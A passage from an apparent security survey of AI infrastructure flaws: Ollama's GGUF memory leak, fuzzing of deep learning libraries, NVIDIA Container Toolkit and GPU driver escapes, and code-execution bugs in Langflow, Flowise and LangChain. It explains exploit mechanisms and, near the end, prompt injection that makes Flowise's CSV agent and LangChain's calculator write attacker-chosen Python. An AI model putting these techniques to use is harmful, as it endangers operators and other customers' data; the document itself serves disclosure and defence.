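llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC server a "fragile and insecure" proof of concept and tells users never to run it on an open network. By mid-2025, the maintainers had stopped writing security advisories for the server. The unusually frank warning justifies treating the server as experimental, but people who follow it and run the server only on an internal network still need to know about new flaws.

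### Ollama: private memory in a model file

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had a memory error even though it is written mostly in Go, which normally stops a program that tries to access memory outside an array. Programmers can turn this protection off with Go's "unsafe" package. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) notes that Ollama used the package in only one place, which is where the flaw, CVE-2026-7482, occurred.

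An attacker uploads a GGUF file that declares a tensor of, say, a million numbers but contains far fewer, then asks Ollama to convert the file to another number format. Ollama reads the full million, running past the file's data into neighboring memory, which can hold other users' prompts or the server's access keys. It saves everything it read as a new model, which the attacker sends to their own server with Ollama's upload feature. Converting from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers keeps the stolen text intact, while most other conversions would scramble it by rounding.

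Cyera scores the flaw 9.1 and estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. Ollama has no login by default, so an attacker could exploit the flaw on any exposed server running a vulnerable version. The fix compares the declared number of elements with the data present. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected.

Ollama had a proposed fix by 25 February 2026, but the flaw had no CVE number until 28 April. Ollama had asked the researchers to get one, and their request to MITRE went unresolved for almost two months before they tried another authority. Before 28 April, operators could not have learned that this update was urgent from a scanner that relied on CVE records.

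### How researchers fuzz deep learning libraries

Fuzzing tests a program with many generated inputs to find those that crash it. For a deep learning library, the inputs are the arguments of its operators. Most random arguments are useless because the library rejects them immediately, so a fuzzer has to learn which arguments are valid.

FreeFuzz, from 2022, ran code from open-source projects and recorded the arguments that programmers had used. TitanFuzz, from 2023, had language models write short test programs. Li and colleagues instead took rules from the documentation and wrote them as formulas. For a convolution, which slides a small window over an image, the output height must be

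(input height + 2 × padding − dilation × (window height − 1) − 1) ÷ step + 1

For an input 128 rows high with one row of padding at each edge, a window of five rows, a dilation of 1 (no gaps within the window) and a step of one, this gives (128 + 2 − 4 − 1) + 1 = 126. A solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a set of formulas, produces one valid combination after another. To push it toward unusual values, the fuzzer excludes those it has already tried. One test case sets the output size of a PyTorch averaging operator to 1 by 67,108,607. PyTorch accepted this size, which no ordinary model would need, and wrote outside the GPU memory it had reserved.

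In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) used another method, which keeps any input that reaches new code and makes small changes to it. A language model wrote the test program for each operator once, and a conventional fuzzer then generated the inputs. This made testing much faster. On the PyTorch operators that both it and TitanFuzz supported, the new method generated about 161 million valid inputs, compared with 127,000 for TitanFuzz.

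Wrong results are harder to notice than crashes. To find them, many fuzzers run the same operator on a CPU and a GPU and report a possible bug if the results differ by more than a set tolerance, which was about 1% in Qin and colleagues' tests. This comparison misses any mistake that both versions share. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, found 31 PyTorch bugs that caused no crash, 30 of which a CPU-GPU comparison would have missed. Li and colleagues ran their tests under an NVIDIA tool that checks GPU memory accesses, and it caught out-of-bounds writes that caused no error message.

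Someone then has to sort through, or triage, the results. Qin and colleagues spent 10 to 30 minutes on each potential bug, checking that it was new and reproducing it in Python. Rohlf's fuzzer for llama.cpp's RPC server crashed the server immediately, but from harmless causes such as commands in the wrong order or messages with an absurd stated length. He had to fix or block these before the fuzzer could reach deeper code.

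### What the fuzzers found

*May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes a fuzzer that uses a language model to interpret the results of each test and plan the next. It has the best record of fixes among these four:

| Study | Libraries | New bugs | Fixed | Security relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *May the Feedback Be with You!* | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 93 confirmed | 53 | At least 2 CVEs |
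| Qin and colleagues | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 42 | 8 | 8 invalid memory accesses |
| Li and colleagues | PyTorch, TensorFlow, PaddlePaddle | 13 | 1 | 7 invalid memory accesses |
| Zhang and colleagues | PyTorch, TensorFlow, MindSpore | 79 | — | 12 CVEs |

The last column mixes CVEs with memory errors, so it cannot give a single security rate. One of the CVEs in the first row is for a PyTorch bug that produces wrong numbers. Most of the memory errors that Li and colleagues found had no fix, and their paper lists no CVEs for them. They tested PyTorch 2.3.1, an old release by 2026, although the developers confirmed most of the bugs.

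### Can an attacker reach these bugs?

A bug in an operator is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can choose the operator's arguments. In a fuzzer's test program, the programmer chooses them, and a programmer who can already run any code on the machine gains nothing by crashing PyTorch from their own script. Zhang and colleagues' 12 CVEs are consistent with this, since none had a severity score above 4.8 and 11 were crashes. TensorFlow's developers had confirmed 21 of Qin and colleagues' bugs and fixed one, perhaps because they also saw little security risk or because they lacked time.

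The objection fails when someone else supplies the arguments, as when users could send embeddings to vLLM. A downloaded model can also specify the sizes that its operators use. Li and colleagues point out that GPUs, unlike ordinary processors, do not stop a program from overwriting its own instructions, so the harm could in principle go beyond a crash.

Most of the crashes are therefore probably reliability problems, but a few could be serious vulnerabilities in some applications. Telling them apart requires tracing a path from a file or request to the operator, which these fuzzers don't do because they test operators in isolation.

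### AI agents that read the code

Yang and colleagues built PHOENIX, a group of language-model agents that look for bugs in PyTorch without running it. The agents start from 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 common types of security weakness. For each fix or weakness, they find related code, describe how a tensor's size, type and other properties pass between Python, C++ and CUDA, and look for a place where one layer breaks an assumption made in another.

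The agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, filed 36 reports, and 31 were real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 and merged fixes for 20. Two conventional code scanners did far worse on the same code. Bandit raised 172 alarms, only one of them real, and the Clang Static Analyzer raised 218, all false.

One of the bugs was a missing pair of parentheses. PyTorch calculates how many communication channels fit in a buffer by dividing its size by the space each channel needs, which is four bytes for every process. With a 256-byte buffer and eight processes, the answer should be 256 ÷ (4 × 8) = 8. Without the parentheses, the computer works from left to right and gets 256 ÷ 4 × 8 = 512, so the check would accept channel numbers far outside the buffer. A fuzzer could find this only on a machine set up for distributed GPU work. (Other bugs on the list, such as inefficient algorithms, have little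 to do with security.)

Two fuzzers using the same language model found 20 bugs, only one of which PHOENIX also found. Reading code and running it therefore seem to find different bugs, so a project with the resources for both should use both.

In 2025, Rohlf had less success with OpenAI's o4-mini, which sped up his work on llama.cpp but missed even obvious flaws, including the address leaks. PHOENIX used a newer model, but it also gave the model narrower questions and the relevant code. When Yang and colleagues withheld the code, 26 of 43 reports were false.

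*Revelio* (2026) uses a similar division of labor to find memory errors in large C and C++ projects. Cheap models first read many files and list suspected errors, and the system then investigates them. With Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 models, it found more vulnerabilities than general coding agents did with stronger models at a similar cost. Attackers can use the same approach on llama.cpp and PyTorch, whose code is public.

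## NVIDIA Container Toolkit and GPU drivers: from a container to the host

An attacker who takes over an inference server usually controls only the container it runs in. To read other customers' data on the same machine, the attacker has to escape to the host. Containers that use a GPU offer two extra routes, through the privileged host software that sets up their access to the GPU and through the driver in the host's kernel that receives commands from their programs.

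### How a container gets a GPU

A container's files come from an image, a package of files and settings that a customer often supplies. An image can't simply include its own GPU driver, because the driver's library files have to match the part of the driver in the host's kernel. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit therefore adds the host's files as the container starts. With Docker, a popular program for running containers, Wiz describes the sequence roughly as follows:

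1. Docker passes the request for a new container to the toolkit, which made itself Docker's default launcher during installation.
2. The toolkit adds a hook to the container's definition and hands over to runc, the standard program for creating containers. A hook is a helper program that runs at a set point during startup.
3. runc creates the container's isolated environment and runs the hook.
4. The hook mounts the driver's libraries, tools and device files inside the container. Mounting makes a file or folder appear in a second place without copying it.
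5. runc applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the customer's program.

Mounting is the risky step because the hook runs on the host with high privileges and handles files that may come from an untrusted source before the container's restrictions are fully in force.

### CVE-2024-0132: checking a path too early

Wiz found its first toolkit flaw in a compatibility feature that lets an image include newer CUDA libraries than those supplied with the host's driver. The toolkit looked for these libraries in one folder of the image and mounted each in another, where programs would find it. This was harmless as long as both paths stayed inside the container.

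An attacker could try to plant a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) to the host's files. NVIDIA's developers had anticipated this, so the toolkit followed every link before mounting anything and made sure that the result was inside the container.

However, the toolkit checked all the paths first and then mounted them one at a time, and a mount can change where a path leads. A malicious image could contain two entries that both passed the check. Mounting the first replaced the original folder with another from the image, in which the second entry was a link to the root of the host's file system. The toolkit then mounted the second entry without rechecking it, and all the host's files appeared inside the container.

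This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a kind of race condition. The toolkit's own first mount swapped a file between the check and the use, so the attacker didn't need the precise timing that many such races require.

Although the container could only read the host's files, Wiz used Docker's socket to start a second container with full control of the host. Docker takes commands through this socket, a special file that programs use to communicate, and Linux lets a program send data to a socket even if the file system is read-only.

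Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 on 26 September to fix it. NVIDIA's security team then found that the fix was incomplete. Wiz kept the technical details private until version 1.17.4 fixed the remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359. Wiz advises operators to leave on the --no-cntlibs setting, which keeps the toolkit from using libraries inside the container in this way.

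The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's more strongly isolated container system. On some versions of Linux, however, taking over a gVisor host through Docker's socket did not work without changes. Installations using the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer standard for giving containers access to devices, were safe because they bypassed the faulty code.

### NVIDIAScape: settings that crossed the boundary

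The next flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. Wiz named it NVIDIAScape and demonstrated it in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, where researchers also attacked Triton. It has a CVSS score of 9.0.

An image can set environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. This is normally safe because the variables affect only the customer's own program. But the toolkit's hook for the same CUDA compatibility feature ran at a stage of startup when hooks inherit the image's variables unless configured not to.

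The standard Linux environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load an extra library before it does anything else. The hook also started with the container's filesystem as its working directory, so the library could come from the image. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an image with three lines of build instructions and a malicious library was enough to run code on the host as root, without exploiting a memory error.

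Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on environment variables before the hook starts. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.17.8 and published its bulletin on 15 July, about two months after the contest. Operators who could not update immediately could avoid the vulnerability by turning off the hook in a setting, but images that relied on newer CUDA libraries than the host's might then stop working.

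In versions before 1.17.5, NVIDIAScape affected only installations that used CDI. Switching to CDI to avoid CVE-2024-0132 could therefore have made an operator vulnerable to NVIDIAScape.

### Why shared GPU clouds are worst placed

An engineer with a private workstation is at risk only if someone tricks them into running a malicious image. A cloud provider that rents out shared GPU machines lets customers upload their own images, so an attacker may need only an account.

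The host doesn't have to be reachable from the internet in either case. Public exposure, one of the four factors US agencies now use to prioritize patches, is therefore a poor guide to these flaws. Wiz recommends starting with machines that run images from outside sources.

Wiz's researchers tried CVE-2024-0132 on real services and compromised more than ten cloud providers, according to a summary of their talk *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025). The consequences varied widely depending on what the attacker could reach from the host.

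At Replicate, which runs models that its users upload, the researchers escaped to the host and found the password for a central Redis database that held the queue of tasks for other customers' models. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) explains that an attacker could have used the database to read and interfere with prompts and answers, including those of private models. Replicate was monitoring its systems and detected the activity.

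DigitalOcean's Paperspace service fared worse because the host held powerful credentials for the Kubernetes cluster. A command to list the cluster's machines returned more than 700, and the credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and stored passwords. How much one machine's credentials should allow is a question of cluster permissions, separate from the toolkit. On Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, the researchers could not reach any other customer.

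Wiz also measured how many organizations had the vulnerable software. Security Affairs' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host* reports 33%, based on more than 100,000 public cloud environments. The headline of Wiz's own post says "over 35%", and Briefly's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* gives 37% for NVIDIAScape. These figures show how common the toolkit is, but not how many of those environments ran strangers' images, the practice that made Replicate and Paperspace vulnerable. That share is probably much smaller.

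Two years later, many providers still had weak barriers between customers. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), the testers report breaking out of both containers and virtual machines on shared servers and gaining root access. They used only configuration mistakes and publicly known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years. SemiAnalysis sells ratings and research on these companies, so it benefits from a dramatic story, but for every finding, either the provider confirmed a fix in writing or the testers verified one.

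Wiz recommends at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. Nanos and colleagues go further. They criticize any design in which a single mistake exposes other customers, even if the barrier that fails is a virtual machine, and their own breakouts support this stricter view.

### The driver in the host's kernel

Even if the toolkit had no bugs, the container would still have access to the GPU driver. Programs send commands to the driver through device files, and most of these commands require no special privileges. A driver bug that an unprivileged program can exploit may therefore also let an attacker escape a container.

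Quarkslab, a French security company, found two such bugs in the open-source version of NVIDIA's Linux driver and combined them. The first, CVE-2025-23300, involves a type of memory not associated with any GPU, so the driver's record for it has an empty field where the GPU's address would normally be. One command used the field without checking whether it was empty, which caused a fault in the kernel.

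By itself, that would have been a minor bug. Linux responds to such a fault by killing the program that caused it and freeing its kernel stack, the program's temporary memory in the kernel. But during each operation, the driver kept a record on that stack and a pointer to the record in a shared list, and it removed the pointer only when the operation finished. Because Linux killed the program before then, the pointer stayed in the list and led to memory that the kernel could reuse. This use-after-free vulnerability is CVE-2025-23280.

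To exploit it, Quarkslab's researcher got the kernel to reuse that memory as a video buffer for the laptop's webcam. An ordinary program can write to such a buffer, so it could forge the driver's record. The driver kept its records in a tree, where each record points to its neighbors. When the driver next added a record, it followed the forged pointers and wrote to an address the researcher had chosen. Linux randomizes the kernel's position in memory, but there were only about 512 possible positions, so the exploit tried them in turn. The program ended up running as root and could read and write kernel memory.

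The attacker must already be running a program with access to the GPU driver, but does not need administrator rights. Quarkslab demonstrated the attack on a ThinkPad laptop and not from inside a container. The published version uses a webcam to reclaim the freed memory, so it would be difficult to use on a cloud server, which is unlikely to have one. Another attacker might find a different way to reclaim the memory, but the attack would still tend to fail on busy machines, and the first bug would still leave most of the driver unusable.

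NVIDIA fixed the first bug by making the driver skip the steps that require a GPU when the memory doesn't belong to one. For the second, it moved the record off the stack, but apparently only in the function that Quarkslab attacked. Other functions still keep their records on the stack, so a new bug that kills a program at the wrong moment might make the second bug exploitable again, though Quarkslab did not test this.

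The two companies also disagreed about timing. Quarkslab reported the bugs on 18 June 2025, but NVIDIA could not reproduce them at first. In August, NVIDIA asked Quarkslab to wait until mid-January 2026 before publishing. Quarkslab refused, since researchers normally allow 90 days, but agreed to extend its deadline by a month to 23 October. NVIDIA released the fixes on 9 October. The deadline seems to have brought the fixes forward by about three months, but Quarkslab published its full exploit only five days after their release, which gave operators little time to update.

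### A driver attack on a live cloud service

Valentina Palmiotti and Samuel Lovejoy of IBM supplied the step missing from Quarkslab's demonstration. They found a race condition that made NVIDIA's driver free the same memory twice, which can let an attacker take control of whatever the kernel puts there next. According to a summary of their talk *CUDA de Grâce* (Palmiotti and Lovejoy, 2025), they used this flaw to escape a container on a live Azure AI service and take over the host.

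This doesn't contradict Wiz's good result on Azure, because Palmiotti and Lovejoy used a different flaw and may have attacked a different service. Their attack shows that updating the toolkit alone does not keep a customer with GPU access inside a container.

### GPUBreach: flipping bits in the GPU's memory

Faults in the GPU's hardware can also make the driver vulnerable. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in a neighboring row flip. Earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs had only damaged data, which made a model less accurate, for example.

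Lin and colleagues targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where in physical memory each program's data is. The tables divide memory into numbered blocks, the smallest of which are 4 KB. If a flipped bit changes a block number by 1,024, the table entry containing it points to a location 4 MB away. Before flipping the bit, the attacker arranges for one of their own page tables to be at that location. The attacker's program can then edit the table as if it were ordinary data to give itself access to all the GPU's memory.

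The researchers kept the GPU's memory almost full to get the tables into the right places. When the driver created a new group of tables, it had to move other data to the host's memory to make room, and the delay was long enough for the program to measure.

With this access, they copied a language model's weights and stole secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library. They also changed a single instruction in a library that PyTorch uses, which reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero.

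The researchers then extended the attack from the GPU to the host. The IOMMU, a hardware unit, limits which parts of the host's memory a device can write to. But the GPU must be able to write to some of the driver's data, and the driver did not check that data properly before using it. False values in that data caused out-of-bounds writes in the kernel, which gave the attacker root access even with the IOMMU on.

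The attacker must be able to run CUDA programs on a GPU with vulnerable memory. The researchers used an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out, and turned off error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits. They found two cloud providers that left error correction off by default on such cards, probably because it can slow the GPU by up to 10% and takes up 6% of its memory. When the paper appeared, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on large data-center GPUs, which use a different type of memory, so the attack is a more immediate concern for workstations and cheaper cloud machines.

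Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing notice on Rowhammer. Turning on error correction is a sensible precaution, but researchers have sometimes flipped bits in ordinary computer memory despite it.

### Toolkit and driver bulletins in 2026

The toolkit had another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in 2026. The official record, published on 1 July and reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), lists all versions up to 1.19.0 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* identifies 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no workaround. Amazon released its fix for Amazon Linux on 20 July, almost three weeks after the flaw became public.

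Red Hat scores the flaw 8.5, partly because the harm crosses a security boundary, from the container to the host. With the same values and no boundary crossed, the CVSS score would be 7.5. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives 8.3 because it assumes a different attack. Red Hat's values describe an attacker who has an account and doesn't need anyone else to act, such as a customer of a shared cloud. Amazon's describe an attacker who has no account and must get someone else to do something, such as run a malicious image.

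In May, an IBM researcher had exploited a single bug in the toolkit at Pwn2Own and won $50,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). Another team tried and failed. The timing would fit CVE-2026-24260, but the contest results don't describe the bug. The bug-bounty site huntr also received several reports of container escapes in the toolkit that spring. One, on huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit* page, describes a race condition in the CDI code, and huntr marked it as a duplicate of an earlier report.

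NVIDIA also fixed driver flaws in its January 2026 bulletin and again in May. The May update covered 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, is a use-after-free in the Linux driver with a severity score of 8.8. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, rated the update high priority and considered the Linux driver flaws the most relevant to its members. Their machines run programs from many users, so they face much the same risk as a shared cloud.

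The security company LevelBlue compared the driver before and after the patch and found the same mistake in 14 command handlers, which processed the layout and length of a request before verifying that the request was genuine.

There is little sign that criminals have used these flaws. CISA's annotation in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* recorded no exploitation of NVIDIAScape on 18 July 2025, three days after NVIDIA's bulletin. OffSeq found no reports of attacks using CVE-2026-24260 by 13 November 2026, and the flaw was not in the KEV catalog. The lack of reports is weaker evidence here than it would be for Ray or LMDeploy, where researchers could watch attackers scan the internet and attack decoys. Escapes from rented containers happen inside the provider's own systems, where outside researchers can't see them.

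## Langflow, Flowise and LangChain: application builders that execute user input

An attacker must run a program in a container before escaping from it. Application builders often make this possible, because running user-supplied code is one of their main features. They also belong to the part of the stack with the most projects. Of the 688 projects that Dong and colleagues collected, 373 were for building and coordinating agents, applications in which a language model chooses and uses tools.

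### How a flow comes to contain code

LangChain and LlamaIndex are libraries that programmers call from their own code. Langflow and Flowise are low-code builders that let users assemble an application in a web browser by connecting boxes. To make the shop's product assistant, a user would connect boxes for the customer's question, the product search and the model. Langflow calls the finished diagram a flow.

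Each box in a Langflow flow is a short Python program that users can rewrite. A saved flow therefore contains code, which the server runs when it builds the flow. Langflow has no sandbox, so anyone who can log in has what Sunkavally calls "remote code execution as a feature" (*Unsafe at Any Speed*, 2025). Flowise also runs users' code, mostly JavaScript.

Langflow resembles Ray in this respect, but an operator can put Ray behind a firewall, while many people build flows to share them. Langflow can publish a flow as a chat page that strangers can use without an account. This is safe only if visitors can run the flow but not change it.

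An attacker who takes over the server can also steal the credentials it stores. These typically include keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, along with database passwords, because the flows need them. Operators often store these credentials in environment variables, which a single command can list.

### CVE-2025-3248: code that ran during a check

Langflow has an endpoint, /api/v1/validate/code, that checks users' Python for mistakes. In February 2025, after a few minutes of reading the source code, Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai noticed that this endpoint accepted code from anyone, even on servers that required a login for everything else.

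The validator was meant to check a user's program without running it. It picked out the import statements and function definitions and ignored the rest. It imported the modules to confirm that they existed, and executed the definitions to confirm that Python accepted them. Executing a definition is usually harmless, because Python stores the function without running its body.

However, some parts of a function definition run immediately. A function that adds sales tax might begin with "def total(price, rate=get_rate())". When Python runs this line, it calls get_rate and keeps the result as the default tax rate, even if the program never calls total. An attacker could replace get_rate() with a call that runs a system command. Decorators, lines placed above a function to modify it, also run at this point. Sunkavally used a decorator in his attack, and another researcher then published a version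 that used a default argument.

The attacker could read the command's output by making the code raise an error, since the validator returned error messages. On a server that required a login, the environment variables included the administrator's username and password.

Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.8, by requiring a login for the validator. The validator still ran decorators and default arguments, so the login was the only protection. This is consistent with Langflow's design, which lets every user run code. Sunkavally could not see why Langflow distinguishes ordinary users from administrators.

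The developers added the fix to Langflow's public code on 5 March 2025 but did not release it until 31 March, in version 1.3.0. For almost four weeks, an attacker could have learned of the flaw from the code change while ordinary users had no fixed release to install.

### The Flodrix botnet

A working exploit appeared on 9 April, and CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on 5 May. Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* describes one group of attackers who used a public exploit from GitHub. They probably found their targets through Shodan or a similar service.

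The attackers first listed the server's environment variables and network addresses, and tried to read the administrator's command history. They then downloaded a script called "docker", which fetched versions of the Flodrix malware for several types of processor. Flodrix makes infected machines flood a target with traffic. It also deletes its own file from the disk and hides the addresses of its control servers, which makes an infection harder to investigate.

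In the case Trend Micro examined, the script started Flodrix with an invalid argument, so the malware contacted its operators and then deleted itself. Trend Micro thinks the attackers were testing which version worked on which server, to prepare for later attacks on the most valuable servers. The invalid argument could also have been a mistake, as the attackers were still changing their scripts.

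The botnet cannot have gained many machines this way. Censys counted just over 500 exposed Langflow servers in April 2025, and some must already have had the update.

### CVE-2026-33017: a public page that accepted the visitor's code

The next major flaw was in the shared chat pages. When a visitor uses one, the browser sends the server a request to build the flow, and the server does so without requiring a login. According to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), if the request included a flow supplied by the visitor, the server built that flow instead of the owner's saved one and ran any Python in it.

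The advisory recommended that Langflow always load the saved flow and stop accepting one from the visitor, because requiring a login would have made the public pages useless. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed the ID of a public flow, which is part of the link that its owner shares. On servers with Langflow's auto-login setting, which gives every visitor an administrator's rights, the attacker could create a public flow first.

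GitHub published the advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on its decoy servers came at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours later. Four IP addresses, probably belonging to one operator, sent the same test command. By 20:55, a more capable attacker had begun copying environment variables. This attacker then searched for databases and files containing passwords.

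Sysdig writes that no public exploit existed and that the attackers built their own from the advisory's description. This probably overstates the work involved, because OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, includes a complete working demonstration. That copy also lists every version up to 1.8.1 as affected and names no fixed version, so an operator who read it that evening could do little except restrict access to the server.

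CISA added the flaw to KEV on 25 March. Corgea's *Langflow* reproduces an advisory in which Ori Lahav, a researcher at the security company Rubrik, also reported that the public pages accepted a visitor's code. His report became CVE-2026-48519, which OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* lists as fixed in version 1.9.2. It isn't clear whether the first fix was incomplete or two people had reported the same flaw. Only the second record lists version 1.9.0 as affected, so an operator who had updated to it might still have been vulnerable.

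### CVE-2026-9198: a login for everyone

The login requirement protected the validator only if outsiders couldn't log in. NVD's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail* describes how an attacker can get an administrator's token from the auto-login function, then use it to send code to the same validator that Sunkavally had attacked. NVD published the record on 17 July 2026, and CISA added the flaw to KEV on 4 August, giving federal agencies a three-day deadline.

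Auto-login is convenient for trying out Langflow on a laptop, but on a public server it removes the only barrier. It seems to have been on by default, so many operators may never have known about the setting. NVD describes the attack as working on default installations, and the advisory for CVE-2026-33017, whose author tested version 1.7.3, also calls auto-login the default. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reports that it was still on by default in version 1.12.8. Safe Security's *CVE-2026-9198* says that operators had to turn it on themselves from version 1.5 onward, but this seems to be wrong.

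Sunkavally considered four older Langflow CVEs "questionable" because they seemed to require either a server without a login or an attacker who could already log in. IBM, which now owns Langflow, took a stricter view in 2026 and assigned a CVE to a weakness in the default setup. Ray's maintainers had disputed a very similar report about their software. Assigning a CVE was better for users because it allowed package scanners to warn about the flaw and CISA to list it.

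On 28 October IBM disclosed two more flaws that attackers could exploit without an account. Both had a score of 9.8 and were present in every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. KIberblick, citing The Hacker News, reports that one was an incomplete correction of the auto-login check. The other involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI applications offer tools to each other. Version 1.13.0 fixes both, but anyone who has relied on auto-login has to set up a password before updating. Nobody had reported attacks by 3 November.

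### Why attackers keep returning to Langflow

Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, list 12 Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, 11 of which their company, VulnCheck, added to its own catalog of exploited flaws in 2026. CISA's catalog includes six of them:

| CVE | Flaw | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Validator runs code without a login | 5 May 2025 |
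| CVE-2026-33017 | Public pages accept the visitor's code | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Server fails to check which website a request comes from | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | One user can reach another's data by naming it | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Server loads functions from an untrusted source | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Auto-login gives outsiders access to the validator | 4 August 2026 |

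By 1 September, attackers were exploiting another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which let outsiders run Python without logging in, according to *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026).

Langflow's design explains much of this. Many functions lead to the part of the server that runs Python, and each needs its own protection, so developers can easily add another unprotected route when they add a feature for outsiders. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes one such case from August, in the function that lets other companies' agents contact a flow. Langflow has a setting that disables custom boxes, but another flaw disclosed the same day let logged-in users bypass it.

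The design also makes lesser flaws more serious, because anyone who obtains a login can run code. For example, the function that serves profile pictures would return any file that Langflow could open. One of those files contains the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens, so an attacker who read it could presumably forge a token for any user. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 addresses trying to exploit the flaw in the second half of August, although version 1.7.1 had already fixed it. Updating does not help if an attacker has already copied the key, so CrowdSec tells operators to replace the key as well.

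Attackers also seem to prefer Langflow's easiest flaws. Sysdig watched one attacker use two flaws against the same decoy in one week. The attacker sent only two requests to exploit one, which scored 9.9 for severity and gave access to other users' data, and put far more effort into CVE-2026-33017, which scored 9.3 and let the attacker run code directly.

Attackers do different things after they break in. On a VulnCheck decoy with auto-login turned on, one attacker installed remote-control software and ran a program that collected passwords and keys in about 20 seconds. Another broke into a decoy in April 2026 through CVE-2025-3248, by then a year old, and came back repeatedly over two months. The second attacker mined cryptocurrency, turned off the system's audit log and then used the machine to look for new targets.

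Part of the increase in 2026 may come from closer observation. VulnCheck set up its decoys that year, and all of the more than 15,000 successful attacks it recorded were against them. GitHub stars only show that people bookmarked a project, so Langflow's 145,000 stars are weak evidence for Sysdig's claim that a large number of servers are exposed. VulnCheck's search found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet, far fewer than the number of exposed Ray or Ollama servers. The attacks are frequent, but the number of victims is probably modest.

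### Flowise: password resets, settings and a model that writes Python

In 2025, Flowise had a flaw that let anyone who knew a user's email address take over that user's account. Services normally email a secret token to a user who forgets a password, to check that the user controls the address. Intruder's *CVE-2025-58434* (2025) explains that Flowise instead returned the token to whoever requested the reset, who could then set a new password. The flaw affected both Flowise's cloud service and servers that customers ran themselves.

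Flowise 3.0.5 also had a code injection flaw, CVE-2025-59528. To connect a flow to an outside tool server, users enter the server's settings as JSON-like text. Flowise evaluated this text as JavaScript and ran any function calls in it, which a JSON parser would have rejected. An attacker could plausibly have used the first flaw to take over an account and the second to run code. Version 3.0.6 fixed both.

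A more unusual flaw appeared in 2026, in the part of Flowise that answers questions about tables of data. Flowise has a language model write a Python program to calculate the answer, checks the program against a list of forbidden operations, and runs it. An outsider can't submit Python directly but can tell the model what to write. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) reports that an attacker could get the model to write code that passed this check. The code then ran in Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside a JavaScript program. Web pages can use Pyodide fairly safely because the browser confines it, but Flowise ran it on the server without a proper sandbox.

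An attacker can exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-70477, without logging in. Its severity score of 9.8 may be slightly too high, since the attack requires a flow that uses this feature and a model that complies with the attacker's request. But the attacker can rephrase the request as often as necessary, so a model that usually refuses offers little protection. Version 3.1.3 fixed the flaw.

### LangChain and LlamaIndex: from text to code or a query

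LangChain had made the same mistake in an early feature. Language models were then unreliable at arithmetic, so LangChain offered a calculator that had the model write Python instead of calculating the answer itself. If a user asked for 17% of 2,340, the model would write code to multiply 2,340 by 0.17, and LangChain would run it and return 397.8.

However, LangChain ran whatever the model wrote. A user could phrase a "math question" so that the model wrote a program to read the server's passwords, a vulnerability recorded as CVE-2023-29374. The developers later replaced Python in the calculator with numexpr, a library meant only for numerical formulas. Users lost almost nothing, because arithmetic needs very little of what Python can do. Langflow can't do the same without giving up its editable boxes.

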